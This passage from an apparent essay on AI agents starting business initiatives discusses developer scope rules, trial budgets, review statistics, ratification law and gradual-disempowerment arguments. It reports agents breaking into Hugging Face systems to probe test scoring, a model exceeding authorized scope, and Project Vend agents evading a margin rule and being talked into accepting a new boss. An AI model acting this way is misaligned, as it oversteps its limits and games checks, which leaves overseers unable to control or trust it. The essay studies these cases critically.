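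Mainemelis offers a theory and doesn't measure how often defiance succeeds. House's medal doesn't show this either, because companies don't honor engineers who defied an order and lost money. Packard also had no reason to include in his memoir any others at HP who ignored similar orders and produced nothing.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to act within a scope agreed with the user. The scope covers the sub-goals a model may pursue, the acceptable costs and side effects, and when the model must stop and ask. A model may not go beyond this scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. If it could do much better with a wider scope, it should tell the user and ask for approval.

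OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compares an agent trained to stay within instructions to a consultant working within a scope agreed with a client. Consultants rarely start an extra project without asking, but they often propose one.

The 2025 version restricted goals as well as actions. Beyond the goals that follow from its instructions, a model "must not adopt, optimize for, or directly pursue any additional goals." Suppose the refrigeration company lets an agent lend sensors to anyone, but its only instruction is to serve supermarkets. The agent may lend sensors to the pharmacy, but under this rule it may not try to build a hospital service. An authorized departure therefore requires both permission to act and a goal from the firm broad enough to include the departure.

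OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously." OpenAI argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. A firm could make a similar argument about profit, since an agent allowed to do anything it thinks profitable is in effect setting the firm's strategy.

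The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, leaves more to the model's judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, without departing from what people intend or escaping their supervision. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers can use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

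*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, from the newsletter thezvi, compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. In the passages it highlights on initiative, a model that sees a new opportunity the user might want should check with the user. It should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, which would rule out House's reading of Packard's order. OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects down to a level that users can explicitly override, so a firm can tell its agents to take more risks.

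In another passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made." This conflicts with the way autonomous initiatives usually succeed, in which someone does roughly that and gets approval afterward. House predicted that HP would be glad to have the monitor, acted as if it had already agreed, and turned out to be right. OpenAI wants a model with the same prediction to ask the user and wait for a decision.

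In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic relies more on character than on rules but takes a similar position on unrequested action. It holds Claude's unprompted actions to a stricter standard than actions Claude was asked to take. It wants Claude to raise concerns when a plan looks mistaken and then respect the decision of the person in charge. It also asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions that this person has forbidden or would forbid if asked.

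House's project fails Anthropic's test because Packard had forbidden it. The refrigeration engineer's managers would probably have said no if asked about hospitals, so her case depends on the stakes. Lending a sensor to a pharmacist is not a high-stakes action while the pharmacist still checks the fridge by hand, but it becomes one if the pharmacist stops checking.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

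These documents describe the developers' aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admitted its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec, and several incidents in 2026 confirm this.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained for long-running tasks and released to a limited group inside the company. According to the report, such models can solve hard open problems, but their persistence also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests before release had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring access.

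The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

OpenAI treated all of this as a fault to fix, consistent with its stated policy. In March it called training that teaches a model to depart from the Spec "a serious bug", so it is unlikely to reward defiance.

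The incidents are also poor evidence that agents would originate strategy if developers let them. METR, an organization that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. They were using forbidden means to carry out an assigned task. House's project was itself forbidden, but he pursued it in ordinary ways, by building a prototype and showing it to customers. Loosening the limits on agents like these would probably lead to more break-ins before it led to a new line of business.

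### What a firm could lose

Training agents to stay within their instructions could still reduce the variation from which top management selects. Lee and colleagues make the related argument that overly strict rules may suppress autonomy and block emergent behavior in societies of AI agents, though they have no data on this. They also note that greater autonomy could help agents both develop new strategies and deviate from intended norms. A developer who wants the new strategies without the deviation has to find a way to separate the two.

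OpenAI's rules suggest that product championing would be among the losses. It consists largely of collecting resources for a project that has no budget, and the 2025 Spec listed resource acquisition among the activities that need explicit authorization. The Spec also required every scope to have a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one. Finding a use for the Post-it glue took six years, so an agent working under a ninety-day limit would have needed more than twenty renewals for a project the company had already abandoned.

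Developers may also be training out persistence, which champions need. OpenAI's long-running model caused trouble partly because it kept going when it met obstacles, and House kept going too. A model trained to give up sooner would be safer but also less likely to push an unpopular idea through its first year.

However, the loss of initiative may be small. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose developer wants its models to stay within limits, usually worked on at least one of the unsolved problems in Kozachek and Srivastava's public-service experiment. Those problems fell within the team's authority, so training for limits is evidently compatible with useful initiative of that kind. Nobody seems to have run a similar test of authorized departures from a firm's strategy. Researchers could do so by training only one of two copies of a model to stay within scope, then giving both the same permissions in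 a firm that has an opportunity outside its strategy.

The case for tolerating defiance is also weaker for agents than for people. House was one engineer risking his own job, whereas every copy of a model would share a disposition to override orders. If the model did so in one task out of 10,000, a firm that gave its agents a million tasks a year would have to find and deal with 100 acts of defiance, most of them probably less valuable than House's display monitor. A manager can also hint to an employee that an order isn't meant too seriously, as HP's research manager more or less did, but an agent that learned to look for such hints would be easy to mislead.

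### Room that a firm can grant

Employees find room for themselves, while a firm has to give agents room deliberately. The simplest way is a trial budget, a small amount that an agent may spend on projects outside the strategy. The OpenAI version of 2025 suggested recording a scope in a form with entries for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest finishing time, and a trial budget fits the form easily:

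- The agent may lend up to ten spare sensors to customers of a kind the company doesn't serve.
- It may spend up to $2,000 within ninety days.
- It may lend sensors only where staff keep doing their existing checks.
- It must report at the end what customers did and what they paid.

The third condition protects the vaccines, which the engineer's private experiment did not.

Limits like these need careful wording. According to a story told at 3M, Richard Drew, who invented masking tape there in the 1920s, wanted a machine that his bosses had refused to pay for. He could approve purchases of up to $100 himself, so he bought it with a series of $99 orders. OpenAI's new rule against indirect action should stop an agent from doing this, but a firm would be wise to cap total spending as well as each purchase.

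The second option is to reserve time. 3M's 15 percent rule lets researchers spend part of their working time on projects they choose themselves. An agent has no spare time, and OpenAI points out in the 2025 Spec that even generating text can use up the user's time and money. A firm that spends $10,000 a month on running its agents could set aside $1,500 for work outside the plan. It would also have to tell the agents to use the money, because an agent that pursues only the goals in its instructions has no reason to spend money just because it is allowed to.

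Management might instruct an agent to try things outside the strategy, which raises the same difficulty as the company that tells its staff to look for new uses for its sensors. It seems fair to call the resulting project autonomous as long as the agent chooses the field and management has yet to decide whether the project belongs in the strategy. If management tells the agent to "try hospitals", the project is induced.

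The third option, a proposal channel, takes the least effort: the agent writes up an opportunity and somebody reads it. OpenAI already encourages this by instructing agents to check with the user about new opportunities. But in a firm like Neptune, where researchers expected managers to say no, most proposals would be refused. The human researchers there could hide their projects until they had evidence, but an agent can't do that if it has to keep its work visible, as thezvi reports that OpenAI now requires.

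### Can a proposal replace results?

Human champions of new ideas usually win approval by showing results they already have, so an agent that may only propose ideas starts at a disadvantage. Suppose a new service earns $500,000 if the idea is good and loses $100,000 if it is bad, and one idea in ten is good. Launching on a proposal alone then loses $40,000 on average, so a sensible manager refuses.

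Now suppose a $2,000 trial succeeds for 80 percent of good ideas and 10 percent of bad ones. Of 100 ideas, 8 good and 9 bad ones pass. Launching those 17 earns $3.1 million, or $2.9 million after paying for the trials, which averages $29,000 per idea tested. The manager should therefore approve the trial, even though it was right to refuse a launch without one.

| Share of ideas that are good | Average result of launching at once | Average result of a trial first |
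|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$88,000 | −$2,000 |
| 10% | −$40,000 | +$29,000 |
| 20% | +$20,000 | +$70,000 |

In the first row, the odds are too poor for a launch even after a successful trial, so the firm loses only the cost of the trial. Trials become profitable once about 3 percent of the ideas are good.

Instead of acting first, an agent can therefore propose a trial rather than a full launch. It then collects results with permission, so before any decision to launch, the manager has the same kind of evidence that the refrigeration engineer had after two years. For a business that can start small, the main disadvantage is delay.

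An agent's proposal is weaker evidence of a good idea than a person's, though. An employee who spends her evenings on a prototype, or risks her job for it, shows that she believes in it. An agent can write a hundred confident proposals in a few hours, so managers would have to judge them by their content and by how the agent's earlier proposals turned out.

Trials also don't help when a manager is nearly sure an idea is bad. If she thinks only 1 in 100 such ideas is good, she will refuse the trial too, even though her estimate may be wrong. A trial budget that the agent can spend without asking about each project avoids this problem. The manager still limits how much is at risk, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms she has given the agent formal authority over small sums, so her opinion of a particular idea no longer stops the agent from testing it.

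A budget like that could have covered most of what House did on his vacation, when he showed a prototype to customers and asked what they wanted from it. It wouldn't have let him rush the monitor into production after Packard said no. An agent in his position would have had to report the customers' reactions to Packard and ask him to reconsider, and nobody knows whether Packard would have agreed.

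## Who would ratify initiatives that AI agents start?

An agent that has tested an idea on a trial budget can report the results, but someone else has to decide whether the idea becomes part of the official strategy. Top management could decide, perhaps after a middle manager has argued for the idea, as in the ventures Burgelman studied. A firm could also leave the decision to another AI agent. Whoever decides may have to judge far more proposals than managers do now, because an agent can write one in minutes, and most will be bad.

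### Ten good initiatives among five hundred

Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared ways of organizing people who judge projects and sometimes misjudge them. In their hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower-level reviewer and a higher-level reviewer both accept it. In a polyarchy, reviewers decide separately, and a project goes ahead if any of them accepts it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

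Suppose a firm's agents start 500 initiatives in a year and 10 of them are good. A reviewer who accepts 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones approves 8 good initiatives and 49 bad ones, so only 14 percent of the approved initiatives are good. The reviewer judges about 90 percent of the initiatives correctly, but most of the approved ones are bad because 490 of the 500 were bad.

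A second reviewer then examines the 57 initiatives that passed the first review. If a bad initiative that fooled the first reviewer is no more likely than any other bad one to fool the second, the reviewers' errors are independent, and 57 percent of the initiatives that pass both reviews are good. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same errors as the first, as a copy of the same AI model might, the second review changes nothing.

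| Who has to accept an initiative | Good ones accepted (of 10) | Bad ones accepted (of 490) | Share of accepted ones that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 49 | 14% |
| Both of two independent reviewers | 6.4 | 4.9 | 57% |
| Both of two reviewers with identical errors | 8 | 49 | 14% |
| Both, when the second copies the first half the time | 7.2 | 27 | 21% |
| Either of two independent reviewers | 9.6 | 93 | 9% |

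A second reviewer who is only partly independent helps little. If that reviewer repeats the first one's verdict in half of the cases and judges the other half independently, the share rises only from 14 to 21 percent.

A good initiative is eight times as likely as a bad one to be approved by a reviewer, so each independent approval multiplies the odds that an initiative is good by eight. The odds rise from 10 to 490 at the start to 80 to 490 after one approval and 640 to 490 after two. If agents started 5,000 initiatives and still only 10 were good, only 11 percent of those with two approvals would be good. The firm would need a third independent reviewer to get that share back above half.

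Stricter review can also lose the firm more money than it saves. Requiring two reviewers to agree, instead of relying on one, keeps out about 44 more bad initiatives but also rejects 1.6 more good ones. This is worthwhile only if a good initiative earns less than about 28 times what a bad one loses. Above that ratio, the firm does better to accept any initiative that either reviewer approves.

The ratio depends on how much the firm commits. In the earlier example, a trial of the pharmacy service cost $2,000 and could lead to a gain of $500,000, 250 times the cost. A launch could lead to the same gain but could lose $100,000, so the gain is only five times the possible loss. The refrigeration company should therefore allow a trial if any one sensible person supports it, and require two independent approvals for a launch. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI*, which summarizes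 a survey of more than 2,000 people, also recommends matching oversight to risk, and warns that too much supervision can cancel the benefit of an agent that acts by itself.

### What people do when they have twice as much to review

The example keeps the reviewers' error rates fixed, but people may judge less carefully when they have more to judge. The best evidence comes from software companies, where developers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before the change goes into the product.

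*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, which accounts for only part of the increase.

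The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

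The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers evidently had a fairly fixed amount of attention for careful review and handled most of the extra work by approving it.

This did not visibly harm the product. The company reversed about the same share of changes as before, and shortly after merging AI-written changes, developers were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

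Studies of public software projects also find that review thins out as AI does more of the writing, although not everywhere:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research software from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the typical gap for AI-assisted changes was 8 percentage points. For developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent. These developers had also received less review than others in early 2024, at about 50 percent.
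- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. People who did not own the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members.
- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. So when people do engage with AI's work, they may put in more effort.

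In the first of these studies, the gap between AI-assisted and other changes disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Part of the decline may therefore reflect which contributors use AI most heavily.

Code review is an imperfect stand-in for ratification. Most pull requests are induced work, and approving one is a much smaller decision than entering a market. A bad code change tends to cause trouble within days, whereas a bad initiative can appear to succeed for years, so stable reversal rates in software are weak evidence of how hurried approval would affect strategy. If the reviewer in the example became rushed and accepted 20 percent of the bad initiatives instead of 10, the share of accepted initiatives that are good would drop from 14 percent to under 8.

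### Top managers and boards

Top managers have enough time to ratify initiatives if somebody filters them first. If a proper examination takes half a day, examining the 57 initiatives that pass a first review takes about 29 working days a year, which several executives could easily share. Examining all 500 would take 250 days, or one executive's entire working year, and examining 5,000 would take ten executives the whole year.

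Even with enough time, reviewers tend to mark down unfamiliar ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), 142 researchers scored 15 medical research proposals without knowing who had written them. They gave lower scores to the most novel proposals and to those close to their own field.

Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Novelty*, studied panels that funded research projects inside a professional services firm. The panels favored moderately novel projects over both familiar and very unusual ones, and panels with heavy workloads were less receptive to novelty. If the same holds for boards and top managers, a large number of proposals from agents would make them more conservative while also giving them more unusual ideas to consider.

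These studies don't show that the reviewers were wrong, because nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out. Many ideas are unfamiliar because they are bad. But an autonomous initiative falls outside top managers' strategy, so it will usually seem unfamiliar to them, and an agent that has read very widely may propose even less familiar ones. Managers of a profitable firm may also prefer not to disturb it, as in Neshenko and Ryall's model.

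Top managers have an advantage over every other reviewer because they can change the official strategy and make the rest of the firm act on it. They also have to explain the change to the owners.

### What a firm loses with its middle managers

In Burgelman's account, middle managers did most of the work that led up to ratification. A firm that expects AI to coordinate its operations may be tempted to employ fewer of them, which in the screening example would remove the first reviewer. Top managers would then have to review all 500 initiatives, let an AI system reduce the number, or ignore most of them.

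The middle manager's review is also fairly independent. A regional manager who visits pharmacies knows things that the finance director doesn't, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes about a vaccine monitoring service. Two executives who read the same summary are much more likely to make the same mistake.

A champion also improves initiatives, which a reviewer who only accepts or rejects cannot do. At Gamma, Korbin's job was to build a broader business around a product that already sold. If champions could turn 2 percent of the 490 bad initiatives into good ones, they would add about 10 and double the number of good initiatives the firm could choose from, which most changes in review accuracy could not do.

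Champions can also put their reputation behind an idea. If a manager with a good record reads an agent's proposal, visits two of the pharmacies and tells the board that she wants to run the service, the board learns much more than it could from the proposal alone.

Not every middle manager has to do this. *Middle Management's Strategic Influence and Organizational Performance* (Floyd and Wooldridge, 1997) reports a survey of 259 middle managers in 25 organizations. Firms performed better when their managers differed more in how much they tried to influence strategy upward and were more alike in how they carried it downward. This is a correlation from firms without AI agents, but it suggests that a firm needs only some of its middle managers to champion initiatives. A firm could perhaps cut many of its middle managers and keep the few who do this well, if it could identify them.

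AI might also let each remaining manager do more. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised managers' own code output by about 86 percent, the largest gain of any group. The estimate covers only 42 managers, many of whom had probably written little code before. It also measures how much code managers produced, while the company was short of people to judge what others produced.

Andon Labs' businesses operate without this layer. According to Fortune, a lead agent acts as chief executive, and agents under it handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. People do the physical work, and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says the arrangement has no human "decision-makers". A barista who notices that customers want something the café doesn't sell can tell the lead agent, but has no manager who might take up the idea and argue for it.

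### When an AI agent approves another agent's ideas

*MiniCorp* reports the larger test of an AI approver. Based on the averages Zeng and colleagues give, the simulated retailer's chief executive agent ruled on roughly 10,000 proposals and rejected about a quarter of them.

| Kind of proposal | Rejected by the chief executive agent |
|---|---|
| Replenishment and logistics | 29% |
| Advertising and pricing | 25% |
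| Customer service | 20% |
| Supplier management | 19% |
| Reporting and bookkeeping | 18% |
| Quality problems | 13% |

The agent rejected proposals most often when they directly committed cash or profit margin. It rejected few proposals like putting a suspect batch of chargers on hold, which spends nothing. Zeng and colleagues emphasize that nobody had told the agent to examine spending more closely.

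A careful finance director might behave the same way, but the rejection rates don't show that the agent judged well. The supply agents may have made worse proposals than the quality agents, for instance by ordering the same stock twice. In the ten difficult situations that Zeng and colleagues set up, the firm proposed the right action and the chief executive agent approved it in 11 of 20 runs. In some of the other nine, no agent proposed the right action, so not all nine failures were the approver's fault. Researchers could replay a week with the rejected proposals accepted to see which rejections were mistakes.

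A rejection rate of a quarter would be far too low for the 500 initiatives in the screening example. The firm would accept about 375, of which at most 10 could be good. The chief executive agent in MiniCorp mostly judged ordinary business, so it might reject a larger share of worse proposals.

The approver in MiniCorp was also unlikely to be independent, because every role runs on the same model and sees the same business data. When the chief executive agent reads a proposal from the supply lead, it is in effect checking the work of a copy of itself that has read the same reports.

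Project Vend shows how approval by another AI agent can go wrong. Anthropic put a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, above Claudius. Seymour Cash said that Claudius needed its approval for all financial decisions and that margins had to be at least 50 percent. It then refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which give up the revenue entirely. A rule about margins is easy to apply to discounts, and the shop seems to have shifted its generosity to refunds and credits, which the rule didn't cover. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash. It blames this on Cash and Claudius sharing an underlying model and therefore blind spots. For example, neither noticed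 that the onion contract was illegal.

Cash's approvals also depended on everyone agreeing that Cash was in charge. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, an employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the company had voted for one suggestion, and Claudius believed him. After another suggestion, Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and the people supervising the project had to step in. A boss's approval is a weak safeguard if the agent can be talked into recognizing a different boss.

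A firm can make AI reviewers more independent by using models from different developers and by giving the reviewer information that the proposer lacks. Models from different developers may still share errors, because they learn from much of the same public text. Giving the reviewer a narrower question may help more. Neither Claudius nor Cash seems to have asked whether the onion contract was legal, so an agent whose only task was to check legality would have had a good chance of catching the problem, even if it ran on the same model as Claudius. This fits Anthropic's experience that the shop gained more from a clear division of tasks than from having a boss.

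The AI reviewers in He and colleagues' study are a more encouraging case. By the end, they covered 84 percent of pull requests with no obvious fall in quality. But software reviewers can run a program to see whether it works, while an AI approver judging the pharmacy service would have only forecasts until the pharmacies had paid for a year or two. The reviewers' record on code is therefore a poor guide to how well AI would judge new businesses.

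### What ratification means in law

Lawyers use "ratify" more narrowly than Burgelman does. If an employee signs a contract without authority and her employer later adopts it, the law treats the contract as if she had been authorized from the start. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, summarizes the rules that US courts apply. It isn't law, but judges often rely on it.

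An employer can ratify by saying so, or by behaving in a way that others can reasonably take as consent. If the refrigeration company keeps collecting the monthly fee from a hospital contract that an engineer signed without permission, it may ratify the contract without anybody discussing it. If it does, it has to accept the whole contract, so it can't keep the fee and drop the promise to replace broken sensors.

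The employer must also know the important facts. Suppose the engineer promised that the company would pay for any vaccines lost, and the sales director approved the contract from a summary that left this out. If she didn't know about the promise or realize that she was missing anything, her approval does not bind the company. If she knew she hadn't read the contract and approved it anyway, a court may decide she accepted the risk. If they were contracts, many of the silent approvals in He and colleagues' study might resemble this second case, as might a manager's single click on fifty proposals from agents.

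These rules assume that the actor is a person. According to the commentary in the *Restatement*, written long before AI systems could negotiate, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and can't be an agent in the legal sense. If an AI agent signs a hospital contract, the company may therefore have no unauthorized act to ratify, because a court may treat the contract as something the company did with its own software.

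Other law supports the same conclusion. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and made the airline compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. Courts have not yet settled what happens when an AI agent does something its user expressly forbade.

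A company may have less protection from its AI agents than from its employees. It can often disown a contract that an employee had no authority to sign, unless it led the other side to believe she had it. When software makes the deal, the company may owe money before anyone there has heard of it. A person who reviews an agent's initiatives once a quarter could find the company already legally committed, which is another reason to limit what an agent can sign.

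Company law reserves some decisions for people. In Delaware, where a large share of big US companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person. The board can hand most decisions to executives, who can use whatever tools they like. But the board itself must approve a merger and declare it advisable, and must also approve a sale of substantially all the company's assets. Shareholders usually vote on both too.

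Directors also have to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, based on a short oral presentation and without reading the agreement. A board that approved a merger on an AI system's recommendation without asking questions would be taking a similar risk.

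The list of reserved decisions covers few autonomous initiatives. Delaware law requires no board vote to add hospitals to a strategic plan, and usually none to give up a product line unless it amounts to most of the company. So the law requires people to approve the sale of a firm but largely lets the firm decide who approves a change in what it does.

### Would competition turn human ratification into a formality?

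Since the law mostly lets firms choose who ratifies initiatives that AI agents start, competition may decide. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system trying to take it. As AI systems become better and faster than people at decisions about investments and suppliers, firms that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind firms that delegate these decisions to AI, and perhaps go out of business. People would also struggle to supervise work that is so fast, large and complex.

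Kulveit and colleagues add that firms will invest less in training people for work they expect AI to take over. This would affect ratification in particular, because executives usually learn to judge new businesses by running smaller ones. If a firm stopped training middle managers in 2027, its board would still approve initiatives in 2040, but the firm might have nobody who could tell a good one from a bad one.

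In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a board could keep formal authority over strategy while the AI systems that prepared its decisions held real authority. The British monarch's authority over legislation has become similarly formal. A bill still needs royal assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and does not test its claim on firms. The company that He and colleagues studied offers some support. Under pressure to produce more, it moved much of its code review from people to AI in under two years. It measured success by merged pull requests, which reflected the extra output but not the change in who reviewed the code, so managers who looked only at that measure would have seen nothing wrong.

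But firms change strategy far less often than they check code. In the screening example, after just one round of review, the firm has only about one initiative a week for people to consider. If each takes half a day of an executive's time at $2,000 a day, examining all 57 costs $57,000 a year, which is less than the cost of a single failed launch. A rival that skipped human ratification would save very little money. It might save time, but official strategies have usually changed slowly, as Intel's did.

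The Intel case also shows the weak point in this reply, because the formal decision came after the factories had already moved. If agents allocated money and production much faster than Intel's managers did, more would change between a board's quarterly meetings. If spending on a new service starts at $2,000 and doubles every three months, it reaches $4,000 by the next meeting. If agents can double it every two weeks, it reaches about $180,000. The board can still refuse, but by then it has customers and contracts to deal with. To keep a real choice, the firm has to stop the growth automatically at some limit until a person approves more, and competition will create pressure to raise that limit.

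*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues instead that people will go on owning companies even if AI does all the work, and that owners have strong reasons to keep control of them. The people who run the leading states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers would help them recognize the danger in advance. The notes therefore predict that power will become concentrated among a few people. Their guess is that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI.

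Owners can refuse an initiative, but they may not want to review it. The same notes point out that an owner could compete by letting AI systems earn as much money as possible with no oversight. An owner who cares only about the return has no reason to ratify initiatives, and would be happy for the refrigeration company to sell sensors, insurance or onions. Many shareholders are already close to this position. So ownership would keep the profits with people, but might not keep anyone involved in deciding what the firm does.

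Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in scenarios like this one, feedback only makes things worse and society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He notes that people have often organized against technologies they disliked, and he expects conflict over AI to change its course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Employees, regulators and customers could insist that a person approve certain decisions, as company law already requires for mergers. Jedlička's examples show that resistance is possible, but they come from other technologies and don't establish that it would succeed here.

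Another question in the notes is whether human ratification is worth defending, since a well-aligned AI system might make better decisions than people do. The screening example shows how this could weaken the business case for it. Suppose an AI reviewer accepts 90 percent of good initiatives and only 2 percent of bad ones. It would pass 9 good and about 10 bad. If the same human reviewer also had to approve those, the firm would avoid about 9 bad initiatives and lose nearly 2 good ones. The human review is worthwhile only if a good initiative earns less than about five times what a bad one loses, compared with 28 times when both reviewers had human error rates. As AI reviewers improve, the human reviewer's contribution to profit shrinks and can become negative.

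If firms keep human ratification only because it catches mistakes, they will probably drop much of it once AI catches more than people do. Ratification would last longer where owners and managers think they have a say in what the firm is for. Gamma could not have worked out its basic direction from even a perfect profit forecast. The refrigeration company's owners might decline a profitable hospital business because they don't want to be responsible for vaccines. An AI system could predict their refusal, but the firm would still need their decision.
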